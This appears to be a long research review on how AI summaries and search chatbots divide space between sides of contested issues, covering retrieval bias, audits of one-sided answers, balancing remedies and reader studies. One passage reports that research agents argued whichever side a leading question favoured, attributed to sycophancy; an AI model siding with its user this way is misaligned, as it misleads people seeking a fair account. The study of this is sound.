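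The difficulty of the task may partly explain the correlation of 0.5. A grader has to predict how one person will feel about a summary from a short statement of that person's opinion. Only one person rated each combination of opinion and summary, so it is unknown how closely two people with the same opinion would agree. If their ratings would also correlate at 0.5, DeliberationJudge is about as good as a grader can be.

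It matches people's ratings much less closely on unfamiliar subjects. On two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible work, its correlation with those ratings fell from 0.47 to 0.20 for representativeness and from 0.44 to 0.05 for informativeness. An official who wanted to use it to check summaries of a new consultation would need to collect human ratings first.

This weakness also affects the finding about minorities. A grader trained mostly on common opinions might give low scores to unusual or hesitant ones even when the summary includes them. The random groups don't rule that out, because they contain mostly common opinions. All 4,500 human raters wrote down their own views, so the researchers could easily check by running the same software on those views and seeing whether people with unusual opinions gave lower ratings themselves.

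Some systems rely less on a single summary and its grader. *Traceable by Design* describes one that goes through a consultation one submission at a time and records each topic raised, with the exact passages that support it. Officials can then look up a rare objection even if no summary mentions it. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine drafts statements that a divided group might accept, then revises them after participants criticise them. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that the revised statements included the minority's criticisms, although support still tended to grow more for majority positions than for minority ones.

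## Answers built from search results

Summaries of debates and consultations start from a fixed set of texts, but a chatbot with web search first has to find its texts. A side can lose space during this step, called retrieval, before the model starts writing. In an August 2025 audit, between 55% and 95% of AI research tools' answers to leading debate questions included no statement for one of the two sides. In later experiments, changing only the documents or arguments a model received often changed its verdict. Retrieval is therefore a likely cause of lopsided answers, though the wording of the questions may explain the audit's results just as well. None of this research measured how many words each side gets.

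### How retrieval can squeeze out a side

A search chatbot can find only what people have published in the places it searches. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang and colleagues sent 11,000 real search queries to several systems. GPT-4o mini with web search took 0.1% of its citations from social media and forums, compared with 8.5% for the AI Overviews that Google shows above its results and 13.4% for the ordinary results. If shopkeepers complain about a city-centre car ban mostly on forums, GPT-4o mini would find few of their complaints.

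The wording of the query also matters, because many retrievers look for documents close to it in meaning. "Why should cities ban cars?" will tend to bring up articles that give reasons for a ban. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* (Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark that found a systematic tilt of about 58.5% towards supporting documents.

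A question's wording also affects how the model answers after retrieval. *FramingQA* (2026) kept the facts fixed and varied only the wording, and nine open models still gave inconsistent answers. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) found that answers to health questions matched the truth most often when the user's wording agreed with it, less often when the wording was neutral, and least often when the wording contradicted it. This order held across models and datasets. The effect may be small if the user only hints at a view. In *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026), models followed an explicit request to support a side far more strongly than an implicit cue. A lopsided answer to a leading question could therefore come from the search, the model or both.

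Ranking determines which matching documents come first. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) audited Reddit Answers, which writes answers from Reddit posts and comments. They based each of 10,000 queries on a real post, so they knew that at least one post raised that exact question. The system retrieved that post for 35.7% of queries from large communities and 42.6% of those from small ones. A post with a score about 2.7 times higher had 24% higher odds of retrieval in large communities and 16% higher odds in small ones. Within a discussion, the system also strongly favoured comments that were already prominent. If most members of a forum supported a car ban, their votes could therefore raise supportive comments and give their side more of the answer. This effect on sides is an inference, because Goyal and colleagues didn't label the sides of any dispute.

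An answer is also more likely to miss one side when it draws on fewer documents. Suppose three quarters of the relevant articles support the ban and the system picks articles at random. If it picks ten, the chance that all of them support the ban is about 6%. The chance rises to 24% with five articles and 42% with three, the median number of sources that GPT-4o mini cited. Real systems don't pick at random, so the actual chances may differ. Agrawal and colleagues report that, on another benchmark, retrievers returned every relevant perspective in only 40% of cases.

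Finally, the model may use some documents more than others. Huang and colleagues scored each cited source with the coverage measure that Li and colleagues used for summaries. In Google's AI Overviews, social media and forum posts scored 22.1 percentage points below the average for the sources cited with them, and sources with a negative tone scored 13.8 points below. An answer may therefore link to an angry post but give little space to the complaint.

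Short sources also appeared to be at a disadvantage, by 17.7 points in AI Overviews, but much of that gap came from the scoring method. The researchers scored each source by its best-matching passage, which favors long pages because they have more passages that might match. When they averaged over passages instead, in a smaller sample, the gap shrank from 21.7 points to 1.1.

### Leading questions put to research agents

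*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested public search chatbots and "deep research" agents, which run many searches and then write a long report. It used 168 debate questions from ProCon, a website that lists arguments for and against positions on contested issues, and 135 questions from experts in various fields. Browser scripts entered the questions and collected the answers, and GPT-5 graded them.

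The grader model split each answer into statements. For debate questions, it labeled each statement as agreeing with the slant of the question, disagreeing with it or neutral. An answer counted as one-sided unless it had at least one statement that agreed and one that disagreed.

| System | One-sided answers | Statements per answer | Relevant statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 141.6 | 87.5% |
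| YouChat deep research | 63.1% | 52.7 | 45.5% |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 30.1 | 22.5% |
| GPT-5 web search | 69.7% | 34.9 | 41.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 23.9 | 12.4% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 36.7 | 13.2% |

The researchers considered a rate of 40% or more problematic, and every system exceeded 40%. With 168 questions, the margin of error is about 7 or 8 percentage points for the lower rates. The order of the first three agents is therefore uncertain, but the gap between GPT-5 and Copilot is not in doubt.

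These rates don't show how often a neutral question gets a one-sided answer, because the questions favor one side. One of them is "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" Someone who types that has more or less asked for one side's reasons, so OpenAI's test might have exempted the answer.

The researchers also asked GPT-5 deep research why we should ban bottled water, and it argued for a ban. When they asked why we should not, it argued against one. Both reports could have passed a comparison of paired prompts as equally helpful, though each contained little in support of the other side.

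Narayanan Venkit and colleagues attribute this pattern to sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with its user. The search may have contributed too, since each wording could have brought up different pages, and the published rates can't separate the two causes. For some systems, though, the pages can't be the main explanation. The grader model found no support in any listed source for 97.5% of Perplexity's relevant statements and 90.2% of Copilot's, compared with 12.5% for GPT-5 deep research. Its judgements of support correlated only moderately with people's (0.62), but even allowing for many errors, most of Perplexity's and Copilot's relevant statements would still lack support in their sources. Asking each question neutrally as well, and comparing the pages retrieved, would help show how much the search contributes.

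### Nineteen statements to one

A yes-or-no measure shows whether a side is missing, but not how much space each side gets. An answer with nineteen statements for a car ban and one against it counts as balanced, as does an answer with ten for each side, although the signed difference in statements for the first is (19 − 1)/20, or 0.9. Removing the single objection raises the signed difference only to 1, but the answer then counts as one-sided. Under the published definition, an answer made up entirely of neutral statements also counts as one-sided, because it has nothing for either side.

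The measure also favours long answers, because they have more chances to mention the other side at least once. Copilot's answers had about five relevant statements on average, and those of GPT-5 deep research had about 124. If both systems gave the other side one relevant statement in fifty, scattered at random, about 90% of answers with five statements would be one-sided, but only 8% of those with 124. Some of the gap between Copilot and GPT-5 could therefore come from the number of relevant statements in their answers.

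GPT-5's own result looks worse, however, given how long its reports are. More than half of its reports on debate questions had nothing for one of the sides. That would almost never happen if GPT-5 had scattered even a few objections at random, so it must have left the other side out of many reports altogether.

Whether an answer counts as one-sided also depends heavily on which statements are labelled as support for each side. The report against banning bottled water mentions that a ban is meant to reduce plastic waste, then argues at length that bottled water does less harm than people think. If the grader model had labelled that first statement as support for a ban, the report would have passed. The researchers compared the grader model's judgments with people's on how confident an answer sounds and whether sources support a statement, but they report no such check for the labels used to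 identify one-sided answers.

### Newer audits

As of December 2026, no published audit appears to have repeated this test on newer systems or replaced the yes-or-no rule with a measure of the space given to each side. The rates above are for systems from August 2025, and their underlying models have changed a great deal since then.

Two newer benchmarks come close to measuring how evenly a report treats each side. *DRBench Pro* (2026) tested 16 deep research agents on how many major lines of research their reports included and how far they followed each one. Agents that ranked high for breadth often ranked differently for depth. An answer can similarly list many reasons for a side without developing any of them. But the benchmark divides knowledge by subject, so it can't show whether one side of a dispute got more depth than the other. *Super Research* (2026) has an "objectivity score" for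 how a report weighs competing arguments. It compares the certainty and distribution of evidence in the report with a reference map of the topic. An answer with nineteen statements for and one against should do badly if the map shows an open dispute and better if it shows a settled one, so any bias in the map would affect the score.

Goyal and colleagues put each query to Reddit Answers three times, about five hours apart. For large communities, 41.8% of pairs of runs retrieved exactly the same posts, and 89.6% of those pairs produced nearly identical text. When the posts differed, only one of the 8,657 pairs produced nearly identical text. Almost all the variation between runs therefore came from the search, so two people who ask the same question on the same day may read different arguments because the system found different posts. This variation affects any audit of search. *DeepTRACE*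 covers 2,727 answers because it ran each of 303 questions once on each of nine systems, so its result for any single question is weak evidence.

### Changing only the arguments

Researchers can isolate the effect of documents by giving the model arguments directly instead of having it search. *MillStone* did this for 107 issues from ProCon. It asked neutrally worded questions and supplied no arguments, arguments for one side only, three for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for both. The arguments always appeared in random order.

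Claude 3.5 Haiku's verdict on whether to take down historic statues generally moved with the mix of arguments it was given, though not by the same amount in both directions. Given no arguments, it was evenly split. It favoured removal in every run when given only arguments for removal, and opposed it in 97.2% of runs when given only arguments against. When the arguments were three to one for removal, it favoured removal in 93.3% of runs, but when they were three to one against, it opposed removal in only 59.4%.

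A single opposing argument sometimes changed a model's verdict sharply. Llama 3.1 405B gave a negative verdict on the Affordable Care Act in 100% of runs when it saw only arguments against the law. Adding one argument in favour cut this to 6.7%. For eight of the nine models, a single opposing argument moved the verdict by more than 50 percentage points on at least one issue. If newer models behave similarly, whether the search results include any opposing document could matter more than the exact ratio between the two sides.

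These are the most striking cases. In 222 of 575 combinations of model and issue, the model took the same side in at least 95% of runs before it saw any arguments, and some of these positions hardly moved. A few verdicts shifted in the opposite direction to the arguments. Arguments against banning TikTok made the small model Llama 3.1 8B 12.2 percentage points more likely to support a ban. The questions also forced a choice between two positions, so a slight change of emphasis could have flipped a verdict on a close issue, while the number of words on each side might have changed much less.

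Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, tested whether models change their answers because of the arguments' content. He gave five models questions on 30 historical, political and religious topics, with three to seven one-sentence arguments for one side, and took the majority of 50 responses to each question. When the open model gpt-oss-120b answered yes or no after reading the arguments as a block of text, it took their side on 60% of topics, up from 13% without them. Neutral results, which included refusals and answers that gave both views, fell from 57% to 23%. Most of the change therefore came from topics on which the model had not taken a side without the arguments.

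Cisneros-Velarde found that arguments taken from another question worked less well than the original ones, which suggests the models were responding to what the arguments claimed and not only to a one-sided block of text. When asked to confirm a view with a yes or no, the models stayed neutral almost every time, with or without arguments. Across all the settings, most opinions that began as negative or neutral did not become positive. Each of the 30 topics accounts for 3.3 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

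### True documents that argue one way

In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) restored the search step. They built a document collection for 210 controversial questions on 42 topics and added documents that argued for only one side. Two people checked a sample of 252 added documents and judged that the supplied sources supported every verifiable claim in them.

The researchers had another model label each answer as supportive (+1), neutral (0) or opposed (−1), and averaged the labels. A score of +0.37 means supportive answers outnumbered opposed ones by 37 percentage points. In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the answers from the five top-ranked documents. On average, the added documents made up between 6.4% and 18.9% of the documents arguing for or against a topic. As their share increased, the score rose from +0.115 to +0.373 when they were supportive, and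 fell from −0.129 to −0.325 when they were opposed.

Search can turn a small imbalance in the available documents into a much larger one in what the model reads. At the highest share, supportive additions were 18.9% of the documents that argued a side, but about a quarter of a random pick from the top 20 results and 35% of the top five (1.74 documents out of five).

Four models from other developers moved in the same directions. At the highest share, their scores ranged from +0.318 to +0.495 with supportive additions and from −0.095 to −0.424 with opposed ones. Gemma 4 31B had the smallest opposed shift. These figures probably overstate the effect on an ordinary chatbot, because the models were told to use only the retrieved documents and not to complain that the evidence was thin. A chatbot that could draw on its training might have restored some of the missing side's arguments.

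### Two for, two against and one neutral

The proposed remedy selects documents after the search and before the model answers. A small classifier labels the top 20 documents as supporting, opposing or neutral, and the system gives the model the two highest-ranked supporting documents, the top two opposing ones and one neutral one. If there are too few of one kind, the system searches as far as the 50th result, then fills any gap with the highest-ranked documents left. The prompt also says that the documents may be unbalanced and instructs the model to weigh the strongest evidence on each side.

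The table gives the scores for Claude Opus 4.8 at the highest share of added documents.

| Added documents | No remedy | Instruction only | Balanced documents only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | +0.373 | +0.256 | +0.153 | +0.024 |
| Opposing | −0.325 | −0.291 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

Most of the improvement came from choosing the documents. A model told to be fair still can't include an argument that the search didn't find, at least when it may use only the documents it was given. The full remedy moved the score between 0.106 and 0.350 closer to zero across all four shares and both directions. At the lowest share, where there was also less to correct, the improvement could have been due to chance.

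With the other four models, the remedy cut the supportive shift by more than 80% but left a small lean of +0.045 to +0.063. The remaining lean could come from the models themselves, the model that labelled the answers, or differences in style between the two sets of added documents. For Gemma with opposing documents, the reduction was too small to distinguish from chance.

The remedy fails when the classifier misidentifies the target of an argument. For a question about a preference for digital voting methods, the system chose five documents classified as two supporting, two opposing and one neutral, but four of them supported voting machines. Two of those four attacked online voting, and the classifier misclassified their hostile language as opposition to the machines. The balancing step had increased the number of added documents from three to four. At least one of the five labels was wrong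 for 30.5% of questions when the additions were supportive and 23.3% when they were opposed. The average scores were still close to zero, although results for individual questions, such as the one about voting, could be unbalanced.

The quota can also go unmet when the search finds too few documents of one kind. On selling birth control without a prescription, the top 20 results had eleven supporting documents and nine opposing ones, but even the top 50 had no neutral ones. The system filled the gap with a third supporting document, and the answer stayed supportive. The quota went unmet in 10 of 420 cases, always for lack of a neutral document. It would be harder to meet for a public debate with few articles on one side.

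### From stance to space

A score near zero can come entirely from one-sided answers, because supportive and opposed answers cancel out in a signed average. Even an answer labelled neutral can give one side more space than the other.

Yang and colleagues came closest to measuring space in a separate test without any added documents, in which a grader model rated from 1 to 5 how well each answer included the relevant arguments in the documents. The remedy, balanced documents with a fairness instruction, raised the average from 4.0 to 4.5. Two people who rated about 50 pairs of answers also scored the remedied versions higher on including arguments, by 0.35 and 0.43 points. The remedy therefore probably brings in arguments that would otherwise be missing. The ratings don't measure how many words those arguments get, and answers of three to five sentences leave little room for that to differ.

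Retrieval probably affects which sides an answer includes, and therefore how much space each side gets. A model that may use only the retrieved documents has to leave out a side that none of them mentions. There is much less reason to think that two documents for each side would produce equal word shares, because one side's documents might be more specific, or the model might use them for the conclusion as well as the argument. Testing this would require asking the same questions with two or three different mixes of documents and counting the answers as Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan counted theirs.

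### Varied documents can all agree

Many search systems already try to avoid repetition, which can look like a way to balance the sides. A common method, maximal marginal relevance (MMR), picks documents one at a time. For each candidate *d*, it calculates

score = λ × (similarity of *d* to the query) − (1 − λ) × (highest similarity of *d* to a document already picked).

Here λ sets how much relevance counts compared with novelty. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the system has already picked an article saying that shops gained customers after a car ban. An article saying that shops lost customers has a similarity of 0.8 to the query and 0.9 to the first article, because it uses nearly the same words. Its score is 0.40 − 0.45 = −0.05. An article on cleaner air is slightly less relevant, at 0.75, but has a similarity of only 0.5 to the first article. Its score is 0.375 − 0.25 = 0.125, so the system picks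 it. The system now has two articles on different topics that both favour the ban, and it has skipped the one that directly contradicts the first.

Agrawal and colleagues make this objection to MMR, and Yang and colleagues' results partly support it. With opposing additions, the score was −0.148 under MMR and +0.038 under the quota without the extra instruction. But MMR selected slightly fewer of the added documents (0.90 per question against 0.99), so their number alone can't explain the difference. With supporting additions, the two methods' scores were too close to separate (+0.197 and +0.153).

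A better selector would look for viewpoints directly. *Learning Marginal Viewpoint Utility for Budgeted Evidence Selection in RAG* (2026) trains one to prefer the document that adds the most missing viewpoints, within a limit of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. Unlike a quota of supporting and opposing documents, it can handle questions with more than two positions. But it too is designed to include viewpoints, not to give them equal space. One document is enough to represent a viewpoint, though one of the study's measures gives full credit only for two.

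### When a fixed quota misleads

A quota of two and two makes sense only if a question has two sides that deserve the same number of documents. On the car ban, some people would rather charge drivers than ban them, but the quota has no place for their proposal, and the classifier might file it under opposition. If the evidence overwhelmingly favours one answer, equal numbers of documents risk false balance. And if the search has to reach the 50th result to find a second objection, the model may receive a poor or barely relevant document and treat it as the opponents' best argument.

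The quota is also based on the number of documents, regardless of their length. The human-written documents in Yang and colleagues' collection had a median of 66 words, but some had more than 300. If two 300-word documents support a ban and two 60-word documents oppose it, the quota is met, but 83% of the text the model reads supports the ban.

For questions about what people think, Agrawal and colleagues favour proportional representation. If 95 of 100 reviewers liked a hotel, an equal quota for each side would give the model two positive reviews and two negative ones, which could make opinion look divided. Their system labels the opinions in each document before the search. On seller forums and hotel reviews, it brought the mix of sentiment in the retrieved documents 18% to 48% closer to the mix in the whole collection. In a blind comparison of 48 pairs of answers about the forums, people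 preferred its answers 79.2% of the time.

Proportions can mislead because the collection may not resemble the public. If a lobby group publishes hundreds of accurate articles against a car ban, a proportional system would present that volume as public opinion, while a quota would still admit only two opposing documents. A quota is therefore safer than proportions when someone has a motive to flood the search results, but not when the documents are a fair sample of the people the answer is meant to describe. Choosing between them requires knowing which case applies, and nobody has measured that for most contested questions on the open web.

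## Whether readers notice unequal space

An answer that gives the two sides unequal space can put readers off if they notice the imbalance, or influence them if they don't. Surveys show that Americans see political slant in AI models' answers. They object when an answer neglects their own side, but hardly at all when it neglects the other side. Experiments show that one-sided AI text can shift people's opinions without their realising it. But almost all of this research changed the arguments, the conclusion or the tone along with the length. No experiment found so far varied only the space given to each side.

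### Slant as readers see it

The largest survey is by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. They compared anonymised answers head to head and judged which way the answers leaned. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views.

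One example shows why this result is about more than space. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes how one of Alibaba's models answered when asked whether the United States should keep the death penalty. The model said the country should abolish it, and mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence. People saw the answer as left-leaning. It took a stance, left out the other side's arguments and gave all its space to one side, and any of these could explain the rating.

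Westwood and his colleagues also asked models to take a neutral stance. People, particularly Republicans, then saw less slant in the answers and thought they were better. A Google model's neutral answer on the death penalty gave strong arguments from both sides and concluded that there was no consensus. Harrison reports that neutral answers were also more likely to contain words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides". The prompt therefore changed the arguments, the conclusion and the tone all at once. An answer with such words might seem just as neutral if it gave one side three quarters of the space, but the survey didn't test that.

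The survey's later results, for models released by late summer 2025, suggest that people value neutrality in general. In Hall's *AI's Political Architecture*, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers they saw as unslanted. Some of them may have called an answer unslanted because they already thought well of it. Republicans also saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did in the same models, so a slant rating depends partly on the reader. Hall found that grader models' ratings of slant often differed from people's, so these models can't replace human readers.

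### Too little for one's own side

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing how readers react to the way an answer divides its space between sides. In the study, 7,434 Americans rated answers on 20 issues, such as abortion, gun control and school vouchers. Each participant stated a position on four issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. GPT-5.4 wrote some answers for one side only and some with one short paragraph for each side. Models also answered in their default style.

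The table gives average approval of GPT-5.4's answers, from 0 to 1, among people on the more conservative side and people on the more liberal side of each issue.

| Type of answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative side only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal side only | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| One paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 |

People rated an answer that argued only for their own side slightly higher than a balanced one, by 0.06 points, and an answer that argued only for the other side 0.21 points lower. Their approval therefore fell about three and a half times as much when their own side was left out as it rose when the other side was.

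Readers rated answers that argued only for their own side about as fair as balanced answers, which gave each side a paragraph. On average, agreement that an answer was fair was at most 2% lower for the balanced answers. If readers don't mind when an answer leaves out the other side, they seem unlikely to object to a ratio of 70 to 30 in their own favour.

However, these ratings may not show what readers noticed. Participants' ratings of approval, bias, fairness and the inclusion of their own view correlated strongly, so all four may reflect one general opinion of the answer. Someone who rated an answer unfair may just have disliked it. On abortion, conservatives' approval was also 26 points lower (on a 100-point scale) for the balanced answer than for the one on their side, which Stray and colleagues attribute to disapproval of including the other side at all.

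The two sides approved of the balanced answers nearly equally, but equal paragraphs may not be the reason. The balanced answers also ended with a sentence acknowledging trade-offs and reasonable disagreement, while default answers could include any arguments and a verdict.

### Feeling represented

Researchers can also study what readers notice by asking them whether an answer represents their own view. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark on that question in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*. A model is "Overton-pluralistic" if its answer includes every view in the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as reasonable.

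The researchers recruited 1,208 people to match the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person wrote an opinion on three of 60 questions, then rated from 1 to 5 how fully eight models' answers represented that perspective. Participants also voted on one another's statements, and software grouped people who voted alike. The researchers counted an answer as covering a group's viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4 ("mostly represented").

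On gun control, for example, the software found six viewpoints. An answer that represented only two of them would score 2/6, or 0.33. If 66% of the participants held those two viewpoints, a second version of the score, which weights each viewpoint by its popularity, would be 0.66.

Across all 60 questions, the eight models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41 after adjusting for question difficulty. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the models represented it would raise the score only to 0.69. Many people therefore didn't feel that the answers represented them, though the scores don't show whether an answer left their view out or gave it too few words. Poole-Dayan and colleagues leave the effect of length and hedging to future research.

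The benchmark can detect when an answer gives a group too little space, but not too much. Each person rates only how the answer treats their own view, so a supporter of gun control could give a 5 to an answer that never mentions gun rights. Opponents' low ratings would reveal that omission. But the score would not distinguish an answer that gave both groups enough space from one that gave supporters twice as much as they needed.

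Feeling represented is also different from seeing an answer as neutral. For seven models and 15 questions that were also in Westwood's survey, models with higher pluralism scores tended to be seen as more slanted (pluralism and neutrality correlated at −0.41). The researchers suggest that a bland centrist answer can look neutral while leaving out minority views. That is plausible, but seven models are too few to establish the pattern. If there were no relationship, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur more than a third of the time.

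### Twelve tweets to none

Shandilya, Dash and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Whom?*, varied the amount from each side more systematically. They had a program select 15-tweet summaries from 50 tweets about the 2016 US presidential election. In one batch, each summary had three neutral tweets and twelve partisan ones. The partisan tweets ranged from twelve pro-Democratic and no pro-Republican to the reverse, in steps of two. Six people who didn't know how the researchers had labelled the tweets rated the fairness of each summary.

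Their ratings followed the split closely. Most called the heavily lopsided summaries very unfair and the roughly even ones very fair. People can therefore notice unequal amounts under favourable conditions. These six knew US politics, had read all 50 tweets beforehand and had been told to judge fairness. Someone who asks a chatbot about a car ban has usually not read the arguments the answer could have included.

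The same people failed to notice a different imbalance. The researchers varied how many of 15 tweets about the MeToo movement against sexual harassment were written by men, from none to 14. The fairness ratings were unrelated to this split. The raters couldn't tell an author's gender from the text, and mostly judged whether the summary represented the various opinions. Readers can see unequal space only between sides they can tell apart. Telling them apart should be easier in a table with column headings than in prose that mixes the two sides, though the study tested neither.

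With only six raters, one person's answer changes the share who call a summary fair by 17 percentage points. Shandilya and colleagues also varied the number of tweets, not the length of each one, so the side with more space usually had more arguments.

### Influence without awareness

An imbalance might change a reader's mind even if the reader doesn't notice it. The best recent evidence that AI text can have this effect comes from writing assistants that suggest how to finish a sentence. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Science Advances, March 2026), by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, reports two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote, while an assistant suggested text that favoured one position. Their opinions afterwards were closer to that position.

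Most participants didn't realise that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them. Scientific American reports that warning participants about the bias, before or after the task, didn't reduce its effect. If people miss a bias that runs through every suggestion, they could well miss a milder one in a two-sided answer.

However, the assistant changed which side the text supported, not how much space each side got. Writing with it is also more active than reading a finished answer. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, suggestions that appeared as people wrote had more influence than similar arguments in a fixed list. A chatbot's answer is more like the fixed list, so a lopsided list would probably have less effect than the assistant did.

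Experiments on persuasion suggest when a longer list might matter. In *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*, Petty and Cacioppo (1984) varied the number and quality of arguments for a proposal, and whether the proposal would affect the students who read them. In one experiment, students the proposal wouldn't affect were more persuaded by three strong and three weak arguments together than by the three strong ones alone. For students it would affect, the weak arguments added nothing. In a second experiment, students read either three or nine arguments, which were all strong or all weak. The number again mattered more to the unaffected students, and the quality more to the affected ones.

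If the same holds for chatbots, an answer with six reasons for a car ban and three against it would most sway people who don't much care about the ban. People who would have to give up driving would examine the reasons themselves more closely. But the students in Petty and Cacioppo's study read arguments for only one side, and more arguments also meant a longer message, so the results don't show what happens when both sides have four arguments and one side's are longer.

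Two newer experiments also don't isolate the effect of space. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* describes one in which GPT-4o wrote accurate summaries of historical events with a liberal or conservative slant, but the slant changed the framing and tone as well as the emphasis. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), lengthening one side of a debate also gave it an extra reason, and the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

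### An experiment on space alone

Older research on persuasion or journalism may include a cleaner test, but a new one would be easy to design. Researchers could write five versions of a table about a car ban.

| Version | For the ban | Against the ban | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4 arguments, 84 words | 4 arguments, 84 words | None |
| More space for the ban | 4 arguments, 120 words | 4 arguments, 48 words | None |
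| More space for cars | 4 arguments, 48 words | 4 arguments, 120 words | None |
| Missing objection | 4 arguments, 84 words | 3 arguments, 84 words | None |
| Stance | 4 arguments, 84 words | 4 arguments, 84 words | "The city should ban cars" |

The first three versions would make the same eight claims in the same total length, so they would differ only in how the words are divided between the sides. The fourth would test inclusion at equal length, and the fifth would let researchers compare the effect of space with that of an open recommendation. Half the participants should see the columns in the opposite order, and the experiment should cover several topics.

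The hard part would be adding words without adding content, since an extra statistic would make an argument stronger as well as longer. One solution is to write two long versions of each item, one that restates the claim and one that explains it without new evidence. If only the explanations persuaded readers, the cause would be better development of the argument rather than length. Either result would be useful, because models' longer items usually explain more.

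Participants would give their opinion before and after reading, then estimate how much of the table each side had. Asking about balance earlier would prompt them to look for it. Suppose opinions on a 100-point scale changed with a standard deviation of 15 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between the second and third versions, the experiment would need about 390 people per version.

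Researchers could answer part of the question about perception sooner by using existing data. Stray and colleagues have published 1,600 answers, each with ratings from about 19 people whose positions on the issue are known. Nobody appears to have counted the words for each side in those answers. Comparing word shares with bias ratings among answers that reach the same conclusion would show whether readers see more slant as the imbalance grows. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan left the effect on users to later research, but they have published answers with the words already sorted by argument, so researchers would need to add only readers' ratings.

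## Whether equal length is the right standard

An experiment could show how unequal space affects readers, but not how an answer should divide its space. Equal length is a sensible default when a dispute is about values and has two recognised sides. It is a poor rule when the evidence strongly favours one side, and it doesn't help decide who counts as a side. Broadcasters and encyclopedia editors faced this question long before AI developers. Election rules for broadcasters come closest to requiring equal length, while the main statements on balance from OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government don't specify a ratio.

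### Equality, popularity and evidence

An equal-space rule gives every side the same number of words. Its main advantage is that nobody has to judge the arguments. Anyone can check the result with a word count, including people who distrust the company behind the model. A developer also can't favour a side by deciding that it has the better case. The rule also protects positions that are unpopular but correct.

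The equal-length rule works only once someone has decided what the sides are. Suppose a city could ban cars from its centre, charge drivers to enter, or change nothing. People who want no change get a third of the answer if it treats these as three sides, but half if it groups the ban and the charge together as ways of restricting cars.

A second standard gives each side space in proportion to its share of opinion among the public, voters or a set of documents. Proportional representation in summaries is one version. The standard makes most sense when the user wants to know what people think. If 90% of residents oppose a car ban, an answer about residents' views that gives both sides equal space could mislead the reader. The standard also gives each resident's view equal weight.

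Dividing space in proportion to support is less convincing as a way to present arguments. Gallup found that 80% of Americans favoured the death penalty for murder in 1994 and 16% opposed it. By 2024 the figures were 53% and 43%. A proportional answer would have given the case for the death penalty 83% of the space in 1994 and 55% in 2024. Some arguments had changed, because DNA tests had cleared people on death row, but most were the same.

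A third standard gives more space to the side with better evidence. Readers may take space as a sign of merit, so giving 100 words each to a claim that hundreds of studies support and one that they contradict can mislead them. This is false balance, which means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence for them is very unequal.

The journalism scholar Sharon Dunwoody explains why reporters quote both sides of a scientific dispute and leave the conclusion to the audience. They often can't judge which claim is true, and saying that one is more likely could damage their credibility. Reporters mean that the truth is somewhere in the range of claims, but according to the audience studies she describes, people conclude that "no one knows what's true". She suggests weighing the support for each claim, which reporters can do by finding out where most experts stand.

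Even if we knew the evidence perfectly, it wouldn't be clear how many words each side should get. A claim that is 95% likely to be true shouldn't necessarily get 95% of the answer. One sentence might be enough to state it and say how strong the support is. Evidence also can't settle how to weigh a murder victim's family against the risk of executing an innocent person.

### Mirrored requests and fair descriptions

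A fourth standard compares what two users get when they make opposite requests. It is appealing because it permits a one-sided answer when someone wants one. A student arguing for a car ban in a debate should get a good speech, and an opponent should get an equally good one against the ban. Anthropic argued that length alone can't establish equal quality.

Equal treatment conflicts with honesty when the evidence is lopsided. A model can't give an essay arguing that vaccines cause autism as much evidence as one arguing that they don't, unless it invents some. A comparison of the two essays should therefore allow for unequal evidence but still check that the model helped as readily with both. A neutral question has no opposite request to compare it with, so the standard doesn't determine how much of the answer each side should get.

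The fifth standard is that each side would accept the answer's description of its own position. In 2011, the economist Bryan Caplan called a similar idea the ideological Turing test. A person passes by stating an opposing view so well that others can't tell them from a real supporter. Fortune reports that Anthropic instructs Claude to be able to pass this test when asked for opposing views.

Asking each side to judge how its case is presented can catch omissions that a word count misses. An answer might give opponents of a car ban 100 words about how pleasant it is to drive and never mention disabled residents who depend on their cars. The opponents would probably prefer 40 words that made their strongest point. They also know the arguments better than a neutral grader does.

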